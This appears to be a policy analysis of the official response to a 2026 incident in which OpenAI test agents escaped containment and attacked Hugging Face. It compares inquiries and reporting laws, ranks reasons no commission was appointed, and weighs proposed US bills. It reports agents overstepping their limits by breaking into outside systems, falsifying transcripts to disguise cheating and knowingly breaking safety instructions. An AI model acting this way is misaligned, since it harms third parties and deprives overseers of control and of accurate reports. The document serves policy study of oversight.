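The institute's disclosure complicates the argument that poor engineering at OpenAI alone caused the Hugging Face attack, because a government testing body and the outside lab that tested Gemini also failed to contain the agents they were testing. Testers everywhere may have been giving agents too much internet access, in which case Heidy Khlaaf's criticism of OpenAI applies to them too. Or agents may have become harder to contain than careful testers realised. Someone with the records of all these cases could compare them, but each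 operator has mostly studied its own.

The institute was right to make the incidents public. But it was describing its own failure, as OpenAI was in August. If Britain sets up an investigation, the institute should supply evidence and technical advice but not run it, much as a company does in an NTSB investigation.

### The European Commission

The European Commission has stronger legal powers than the White House task force. Its AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models under the EU's AI Act, has had enforcement powers since August 2. The Commission can open a case against a developer it suspects of breaking the Act, and the maximum fine is 3% of annual sales.

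In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a summit in Dublin that the EU AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and the three organisations whose systems an Anthropic model had entered, and covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report.

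In early December, the Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although some accounts, including Fischer and Presta's article and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), describe this as an investigation. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on December 6 that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January.

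The AI Act may not fit these incidents well, because it exempts research and both cases happened during testing. The sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

It is also disputed whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack at all. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and the attack arguably had none of them. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

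A formal case would probably give the Commission access to evidence that METR never saw. But it would have the usual limits of an enforcement case, and the companies would be answering under the threat of a large fine.

### How the responses compare

None of these responses has yet included both the power to compel evidence and a published explanation of what went wrong. The scores below use the same six features as the earlier comparison with the Rogers Commission.

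| Response | Independence | Power to compel evidence | Technical expertise | Scope | Publication | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's inquiry | Partial: outside the industry, but political | Partial: Senate committees can issue subpoenas, but he began with a letter | Unclear | Broad: several incidents and OpenAI's policies | No findings known | Unclear |
| Super Intelligence Force | Partial: it also works with the companies on standards | None of its own | Partial: science advisers will report on AI risk | Broad on policy, but not aimed at causes | Partial: statements, but no findings | Partial: a reporting system in preparation |
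| FTC and state attorneys general | Strong | Strong: subpoenas | Unclear | Narrow: violations of law | No findings known | Potentially strong: orders and penalties |
| Australia's rapid review | Weak: agencies reviewed their own arrangements | Unclear | Strong: cybersecurity and AI specialists | Narrow: mainly the government's readiness | Partial: recommendations only | Strong on paper: all 18 accepted, with a law planned |
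| UK AI Security Institute | Weak: it ran the tests itself | Not needed for its own tests | Strong | Narrow: two agents | Partial: its own public account | Unclear |
| European Commission | Strong | Strong, if it opens a formal case | Unclear | Narrow: compliance with the AI Act | No findings so far | Potentially strong: fines |

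## Why has no commission been appointed?

No official has publicly given a reason, and there is no public sign that anyone in the White House considered a commission and rejected it. So any explanation is an inference from officials' general statements about AI, the wording of laws, or earlier disasters. Several reasons probably contributed.

### Nobody died

The attack on Hugging Face injured no one. Even one supporter of a new federal investigative agency, quoted by Common Dreams, said that "we've been lucky so far" because "the harms have been limited."

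The Rogers, 9/11 and Deepwater Horizon commissions all followed deaths, but a president can appoint one when no one has died, as Carter did after the Three Mile Island accident.

President Carter, however, faced a frightened public after Three Mile Island. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it had already shut the agents out, and nobody had to flee. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that some AI security experts had predicted that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure to make policymakers act. The Hugging Face attack may deserve that name for the lessons it offers, but it caused far less public fear.

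The fact that few people felt threatened is therefore a good explanation for why no commission has been appointed, and a better one than the fact that nobody died.

### What the reporting laws cover

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines four kinds of incident:

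1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

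A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

The Hugging Face attack was a loss of control, but it fails the third test because it hurt nobody. It fails the first test for the same reason, and it fails the second because no estimate of the damage comes close to the required $1 billion.

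The fourth is less clear-cut. In July, KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A month later, METR reported that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts and tried to make their cheating look legitimate.

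The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thought the danger was serious. In its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. But most of the falsified entries were small tests, and California officials placed the incident below the reporting threshold. Their reading is defensible, though the attack was not as clearly outside the law as early coverage suggested.

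New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, was not yet in force in July. Lawmakers amended it in March 2026, bringing it closer to California's law, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the act's four kinds of critical safety incident are essentially the same as California's. An identical attack next year, with the law in force, would therefore raise the same doubt in New York.

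Toner (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no current policy on advanced AI would have forced the companies to alert the public or any government. She agrees with California's officials about that state, but she may be wrong about Europe. Legal experts there disagree about whether the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covered the attack, because the Act defines such incidents by their consequences.

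Gaps in the reporting laws explain little about why no commission has been appointed. A report under SB 53 contains a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and it is exempt from California's public records law. State officials would have learned less from it than Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made public. Reagan's decision to appoint the Rogers Commission did not result from a reporting law either.

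More importantly, no law requires an investigation after an AI agent incident, as federal law does after a plane crash. Someone had to decide to investigate, so inaction was enough to prevent a commission.

### A private company's failure

The government owned the shuttle, so Reagan was answerable for Challenger in a way that Trump was not for a test inside OpenAI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to stating this view officially. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he said in September that the Hugging Face incident was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". He added that AI companies needed to take responsibility for themselves and could slow down whenever they wanted.

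Bessent was rejecting the idea that the government should shield AI companies from legal liability, and had not been asked about a commission. His position fits fairly well with appointing one, because it is hard to hold managers responsible without finding out what they knew.

Earlier presidents appointed commissions to investigate accidents at private companies, including those at Three Mile Island, which a utility ran, and the Macondo well, which BP ran. In both cases a federal regulator had approved what the company was doing, so the president also had to explain the government's part. No federal agency, however, had licensed OpenAI's tests.

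The government did have some involvement, though. Kahn and Forlini report that, according to OpenAI, officials had asked the company to hold back the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol. After talks about the model's safeguards, OpenAI made it widely available on July 9. Within days, other copies of Sol were taking part in the attack, with the safeguards switched off for testing. Toner argues that by focusing on release dates, the government misses what companies do with their models internally. A commission could have examined that gap in the government's approach, which might be one reason the White House would not want one, though this is speculation and no public evidence supports it.

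### OpenAI investigated first

OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models were responsible. Four days later it said it was conducting a "thorough review" with outside advisers, and by the end of the month it had brought in METR. Anyone who wanted the facts first could reasonably wait for the two resulting reports, which came out on August 26.

OpenAI also held almost all the evidence, but so did NASA after the loss of Challenger, and Reagan still appointed a commission.

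Unlike NASA, however, OpenAI does not have to obey a presidential order. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman declined Senator Josh Hawley's invitation to testify at a hearing on September 30. He could also have refused to testify before a presidential commission unless Congress had given it subpoena power. Without that power, a commission would have been less useful, but there is no sign that anyone decided against one for that reason.

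Official interest continued after OpenAI published its report. Hawley opened his investigation two weeks later and drew on the report for his main accusation.

### Self-regulation and China

Of the possible reasons not to appoint a commission, officials spoke most openly about their desire for AI companies to regulate themselves and their worry about losing ground to China.

Bessent was worried about China before the attack. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

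Trump was fairly open to new rules when he first responded to the attack. On July 29 he said his administration was weighing controls but also had to stay ahead of China, according to *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

Trump was more dismissive by September. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted at his golf resort in Ireland that AI needed some regulation, but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted some guardrails and a meeting with industry leaders, but said that "we don't need everybody to panic right now."

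Within days Trump posted that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported the September 29 accord, which included internal and external reviews. At the same event, a reporter asked who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime like hacking. Trump replied, "It's not AI, it's SI", and said the technology had a new name, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026).

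These statements are good evidence of what the administration wanted, but none of them mentions an inquiry. The administration was also willing to intervene when a model alarmed it. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, including its own staff, and the government lifted the controls two weeks later. The White House can take such a measure quickly and keep control of it, whereas an independent commission takes months and may criticise the President who appointed it. An administration could easily prefer export controls to a commission without objecting to government action in general.

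A commission would not by itself have slowed American AI development. OpenAI could have kept training models while investigators read transcripts and interviewed staff. Officials might still have feared that an inquiry would lead to a halt, since the shuttle was grounded for more than two and a half years after Challenger.

At the September hearing Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, questioned the worry about China, doubting that a country that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. The administration seems to have decided that it could compete with China and still talk with it about accidents. In early October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that the administration planned to propose such a system. By November the two governments had set up a dialogue that covers communication about serious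 incidents, with no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). If the United States can discuss such incidents with China, its main rival, then competition is a poor reason not to investigate them at home.

Presidential reluctance is also an incomplete explanation, because Congress can create a commission by law, as it did after the September 11 attacks.

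### What critics asked for

On July 31, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, published *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) with about 40 other organisations and ten individuals, most of them academics. The signatories ranged from the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of AI, to Friends of the Earth and an association of voice actors. They called the attack a "historic inflection point". They asked Congress to open an investigation immediately and to consider stronger legal safeguards, but did not ask for a commission.

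Branch (2026), who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI policy, wrote in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the group wanted congressional hearings and all the incident reports and technical findings. Branch particularly wanted to know what happened after Hugging Face repelled the agents and before OpenAI discovered what they had done. METR's investigation did not cover that period, so what the public knows about it comes mostly from OpenAI.

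Others asked for different things. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of incidents. Writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) wrote in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should evaluate systemic failures with a view to regulation. The experts in Common Dreams wanted a permanent agency.

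Unlike the families of the September 11 victims, these critics did not campaign for a temporary commission. This probably made it easier not to appoint one, although Reagan and Carter appointed commissions before anyone could have organised a campaign.

### The pressure from other reviews

On September 10, Hawley opened his investigation, which was roughly what Public Citizen had asked for. The hearing followed three weeks later. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, which means that about one in eight joined the message board. But none of the five witnesses Liu names worked for OpenAI at the time, and much of the hearing concerned other subjects, such as legal liability, competition with China and attacks on water utilities.

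A hearing like this can satisfy people who want Congress to act, even though it doesn't establish why OpenAI let the June test continue. The FTC's inquiry and the White House accord may have had the same effect. In 2002 George W. Bush's White House openly cited Congress's inquiry as a reason not to create a September 11 commission.

In 2026, however, nobody is on record as citing the other reviews as a reason to oppose a commission, so the evidence for this explanation is mostly timing. The reviews may even have increased the pressure for one. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, told senators that the recent incidents "are our warning shots".

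### What Hugging Face wanted

The victims of some disasters force the government to act, but Hugging Face did not try to. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and then publicly asked for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, and he wanted $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences. Kahn and Forlini note that neither company called for more regulation.

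Hugging Face had commercial reasons to settle the matter directly. OpenAI was a customer, and $100 million of computing power is worth more to a company than an official report. An inquiry would also have examined Hugging Face's own security. These motives are guesses, but most companies in its position would have them.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29, accusing it of breaking California's computer-access law. The nonprofit asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not publicly known to have sued.

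A company suffered most of the damage and had something to gain from a quiet agreement, whereas bereaved families usually have much less reason to stay quiet. This matters more than the lack of a lawsuit by Hugging Face. A lawsuit might have brought out internal documents, but it would not have been a step towards a commission. No lawsuit prompted Carter or Reagan to appoint one.

### A warning or a publicity stunt?

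Some people did not believe that anything serious had happened. *A big week for AI denialism*, a column in the newsletter Platformer, describes the replies its author received on the social network Bluesky. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Some replies called the attack a marketing stunt by a company that needed investors. Others said there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions.

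The marketing theory is hard to believe. OpenAI lost control of its models and took about a week to learn what they had done to another company. No sensible business would arrange that to impress its customers. But the suspicion draws on past experience, because AI companies have often warned that their products are dangerously powerful, and those warnings also advertise the products. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's description of its test system as highly isolated was "either a cop out or a marketing strategy". He suspected an ordinary failure of control in OpenAI's laboratory.

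People like Williams took the attack seriously and disagreed about what it showed. The UN panel saw merit in both readings. It thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. Such disagreement is a reason for an inquiry. The commissioners in 1986 also had to sort out competing theories, including sabotage.

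Public doubt probably had little direct influence, but doubt in the White House may have had more, since a president who doubts the danger has little reason to investigate it. Wilkins (2026, *Trump Handlers Cut Event*) reported that Trump had earlier called rogue AI a "hoax" and that he ended a session with reporters when one began to challenge him about it.

### Too early, or the wrong tool?

A commission in July would arguably have been premature, because OpenAI was still finding out what it had done. According to Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI shut down the research models on July 23 and stopped training and running them on July 25, but on July 29 it found one last version still active. METR's researchers first visited that day. Commissioners appointed that week would have had to work with facts that changed daily.

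The Rogers Commission started under much the same conditions, and it benefited from starting early because it was able to change who ran NASA's internal investigation. An inquiry that waits until the company has finished its own investigation will depend more on what the company chose to keep and whom it chose to ask.

It is not too late to appoint a commission. One created as late as October 2027 would still follow OpenAI's admission sooner than the 9/11 Commission followed the attacks. But Carter, Reagan and Obama each appointed commissions within about a month of a disaster. Trump has not done so in more than four months, so a commission will now more likely need a push from Congress.

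Another objection is that a commission would be the wrong tool. Nguyen and colleagues come closest to making it, though they write about official investigations in general. They argue that inquiries that start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it", because such inquiries make the attack look like a strange new problem that no manager could have foreseen. They would prefer investigators to start with the people who designed the tests and kept them running, and to treat the attack as an ordinary failure of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

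This is a good argument against narrow terms of reference, and METR's terms had exactly this fault. It is a weaker argument against commissions, since the Rogers Commission examined both the rubber seals and the managers who had overruled the engineers.

The number of incidents is a better reason to doubt that a commission is the right tool. According to Nguyen and colleagues, outside researchers or the companies affected have disclosed at least a dozen more cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI. Anthropic and Google have also had incidents. If a commission spent a year on one attack, its findings might be out of date by the time it reported. But there is no public sign that officials held back from appointing one in July because they were planning something more permanent.

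### Ranking the explanations

The ranking below gives most weight to what officials said, less to comparisons with earlier disasters, and least to timing alone. The top two explanations reinforce each other, because the president preferred self-regulation and the public was not frightened enough to change his mind.

| Rank | Explanation | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The administration preferred self-regulation and worried about China | Strong: repeated public statements by the President and the Treasury secretary | None of the statements concerns a commission, and Congress could have created one anyway |
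| 2 | The harm was small and few people felt threatened | Fairly strong: even critics concede it, and most comparable commissions followed deaths | Three Mile Island killed nobody |
| 3 | The failed system belonged to a company | Moderate: Bessent placed responsibility on OpenAI's management | Carter and Obama investigated private companies |
| 4 | No law required an investigation | Moderate: the gap is clear in the law | Presidents have never needed such a law to appoint a commission |
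| 5 | Few people asked for a commission | Moderate: the main critics asked for other things | Reagan and Carter acted without a campaign |
| 6 | Other reviews reduced the pressure | Weak: timing, and a similar argument in 2002 | Nobody is on record as making the argument in 2026 |
| 7 | OpenAI held the evidence and published first | Weak: timing | NASA also held the evidence, and OpenAI's report prompted new questions |
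| 8 | Observers disagreed about whether the attack was serious | Weak, except for Trump's own doubts | Disagreement is usually a reason to investigate |
| 9 | Hugging Face did not sue | Very weak: inference from its public requests | Earlier commissions did not depend on lawsuits |

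## Which institutions could investigate AI incidents?

No American institution currently has both the power to find out why an AI agent misbehaved and the engineers to do it. The Commerce Department has a testing centre with the right engineers, but companies are free to ignore it. Congress can compel evidence but would have to hire or borrow technical staff. Most of the bills before Congress would require developers to report incidents but would not make anyone responsible for finding out why they happened.

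### The government's own testers

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests advanced AI models for the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was still its name in the summer of 2026.

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who had once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. His former job would raise questions in an investigation of OpenAI. But barring people with such ties would exclude much of the field, and the Rogers Commission managed with members who had similar ties to NASA.

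In May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and all the agreements were voluntary. Testing before release would probably also have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

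The White House soon began to restrict what the centre could say. CNN reported that the centre deleted the May announcement within days, at the White House's request, because it would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order. CNN also reported that some officials wanted to move the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence. Others replied that only the centre had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

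In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, an Associated Press article published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

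The AP also found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The Commerce Department had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute was filling in. The AP put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, CNN reported a budget of less than $15 million and a staff of about 30, less than a tenth of the NTSB's.

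Some people told the AP that working closely with the White House could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. That may help CAISSI as a testing centre, since officials have tended to overlook its results, but such closeness would be bad if it investigated incidents. CAISSI could hardly examine the government's talks with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol while reporting to the people who may have held them.

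An investigator that cannot publish its findings is also of little use to other developers. CAISSI would be more useful lending experts to another body's inquiry, as the NTSB lent a metallurgist to the Rogers Commission.

### The NTSB and the cyber agencies

The NTSB has the powers that CAISSI lacks, but only in transport. If an AI agent caused a train crash, the board could take the developer's records and ask why it happened. It has no authority over a break-in at a company that hosts AI models.

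Congress could give the NTSB a new department for AI. The board already has rules for using company engineers without letting them control an investigation, and a few dozen agent incidents a year would add little to its caseload of well over a thousand. But its staff are already stretched and specialize in engines, rails and human fatigue. A new AI department would have to recruit from the same small group of people as CAISSI, so the main benefit of putting it in the NTSB would be independence.

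CISA, the cybersecurity agency, knows a lot about computer break-ins, but after the Salt Typhoon case it has good reason to keep its emergency help to companies separate from any investigation. It would do better to contribute technical evidence than to run the inquiry.

The Cyber Safety Review Board is a more realistic candidate. If Biden's order is still in force, as it was in September 2025, the Department of Homeland Security could appoint new members without a new law. Like the old members, they would have no subpoena power, so they could do little if a company refused to cooperate. The two bills for a new cyber and AI review board, neither of which is law, would create something closer to an investigator than the reporting bills would.

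### Congress and the President

Congressional committees can already subpoena OpenAI. Either chamber can also set up a select committee, a temporary panel for one subject, by its own vote and without the President's signature. Some people support a permanent Senate committee on AI, which would have more time to build a technical staff. Both kinds of committee would have the same weakness as Josh Hawley's inquiry, because the questioners would be politicians who also have to pass bills and win elections.

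*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that Democrats take over Congress in January. Hawley, a Republican, will then presumably lose the chairmanship he used to open his investigation. The new chair could continue, restart or drop it. An NTSB investigation does not depend on an election in this way.

The same article shows how fast Congress can move against a large company. In the first week of December, members of both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China, and subpoenas for its board looked likely. Hashim and colleagues describe the members' "spectacular vitriol". An OpenAI engineer who had misread an alert in June would probably not explain the mistake candidly under such questioning. A select committee would learn more if professional staff interviewed witnesses privately and the committee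 held hearings at the end.

Trump could create a presidential commission by executive order and borrow staff from CAISI, the FBI and the NTSB, though he has shown little interest in an investigation. The commission could not subpoena companies unless Congress passed a law giving it that power. Its independence would depend on whom he appointed and what he asked them to examine.

His Super Intelligence Force instead gave developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor already working with a company could reach the evidence much sooner than METR did. But the company chooses the auditor, and an auditor investigating the failure of safeguards it had approved would be judging its own work.

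### What the bills would allow

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of agreement on how to regulate advanced AI. Developers would publish safety frameworks, which are plans for managing the risks of their models. Most of the 2026 bills would also require incidents to be reported, and several would let the government stop a dangerous model. Few deal with the step in between, finding out what caused the incident.

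#### Moran's subpoenas

The clearest exception is a bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require designated developers to notify the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of learning about an incident, according to *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA. The Secretary could then investigate and issue subpoenas. A company that failed to report could face a fine of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a new violation.

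The list of reportable incidents is broad, and an incident can qualify even if nobody is hurt. The list includes models that deceive their evaluators and models that try to "evade human oversight or resist shutdown" (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). If the law had been in force and Commerce had designated the models involved, OpenAI would arguably have had to report its agents' escapes onto the internet by early June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It would also have had to tell Commerce about the Medicare breach by August 19 at the latest, three weeks before it told Australia.

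The bill would also prevent material that a company creates only to prepare a report from being used as evidence against it in a civil, criminal or administrative case. A prosecutor could still demand transcripts and internal messages, because those exist whether or not anyone writes a report. The rule on NTSB reports has a similar effect.

PRIA mentions the subpoenas together with the fines, so Commerce might use them mainly to catch companies that fail to report, and pay less attention to why an incident happened. The reports would also be exempt from public disclosure. Commerce would have to warn congressional leaders about an imminent danger within 48 hours, but it does not appear to have a duty to publish its findings, so other developers might never learn the cause.

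#### Warner's board

U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The board's listed duties are to design tests of dangerous capabilities and develop best practices; they do not include investigating incidents. Its members would come from five parts of the government and from outside it, including experts who work for AI developers.

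The reporting system in Warner's bill is voluntary, but its definition of a safety incident is good. It includes any event that materially increases the risk of harm to people, property or the environment, so it covers near misses. Under the bill, the government would also group reports about the same event under a single identifier and keep a public database, which would help anyone looking for a pattern across companies.

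The compulsory part would require a developer to give the NSA access to an advanced model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A developer that didn't would have a week to comply before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day. This requirement would not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research model.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill counts any "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), whereas California's law also requires death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore almost certainly have counted under the bill.

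Under the July bill, a developer would have 72 hours to report such an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The report would only have to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could not subpoena anything further, such as the emails of the people who had been running the model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, even one running only inside the company, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

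The FRONTIER Act would also create a weak office for this work. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and the bill would provide no money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes the same criticism.

Trahan has since released a revised version of the July bill. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. The July bill would have overridden some state AI safety laws, while the revision leaves stronger state laws alone. Hashim and colleagues consider the revision the least prescriptive of the three main bills under discussion, and they mention no new power to investigate incidents.

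#### Licences and resident evaluators

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verification organisations.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

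Evaluators working inside OpenAI would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the message boards in May. After an incident, they could preserve transcripts on the first day and tell investigators whom to interview. But they should not lead the investigation, because they would have tested the models before the company deployed them internally, and any serious failure would raise the question of what they had missed. The Kemeny Commission blamed the regulator for much of what went wrong at Three Mile Island, a conclusion the regulator was unlikely to have reached about itself.

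The liability rule could make incidents harder to investigate. It would give developers a strong reason to prevent incidents, but also an equally strong reason to let lawyers handle every question after one happened. A bill that includes the rule needs some protection for what employees tell investigators.

#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the outside evaluators who would assess companies for catastrophic risk could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the easiest audit. Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and that the court would give no weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators.

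Hashim criticizes the draft but credits it with useful provisions on company security and containment failures. Requiring a court order also makes more sense for investigations than for emergencies, because there may not be time for a lawsuit while a model is attacking other companies. The NTSB has to go to court when someone defies a subpoena, and this does not seem to have stopped it from finding the causes of accidents. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's language on overriding state laws.

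#### The bills side by side

The table also includes the AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

| Proposal | Report | Investigate | Compel | Publish | Status in early December 2026 |
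|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Within 7 days | Yes, by Commerce | Subpoenas and fines | No: reports are confidential | Introduced in the House, with two Democratic cosponsors |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Voluntary | Not among the new board's duties | Access to models before release | Public database of incidents | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Within 72 hours | No | Orders to suspend a model, but no subpoenas | Developers' safety frameworks | In House committees |
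| FRONTIER Act, revised | Unclear | Unclear | Power to block models | Unclear | Released by Trahan |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Unclear | Unclear | Approval needed before release | Unclear | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Yes | Evaluators test models inside companies | Penalties and emergency orders | Unclear | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Unclear | Outside evaluators assess risk | Court orders to block a model | Unclear | Circulated to lawmakers |
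| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Yes | Unclear | Shutdown orders | Unclear | Unveiled in July |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act since the day in July when it was introduced and referred to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

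Starting again would let them combine the bills. Jacobs cosponsored Moran's bill and helped write the SAFE AI Act, so she could easily add the subpoena power from his bill to hers.

### California

California could act before the federal government does. Several of the biggest AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are headquartered in San Francisco, so their staff and records are within reach of the state's courts. The state attorney general is already investigating, but as an enforcement case.

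The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires, has a broader interest in safety. It could house a small investigation team, though the legislature would probably have to give it new powers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, says that California still has to decide how to sort the reports it receives. It also calls on the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The state would need to do both before the office could investigate.

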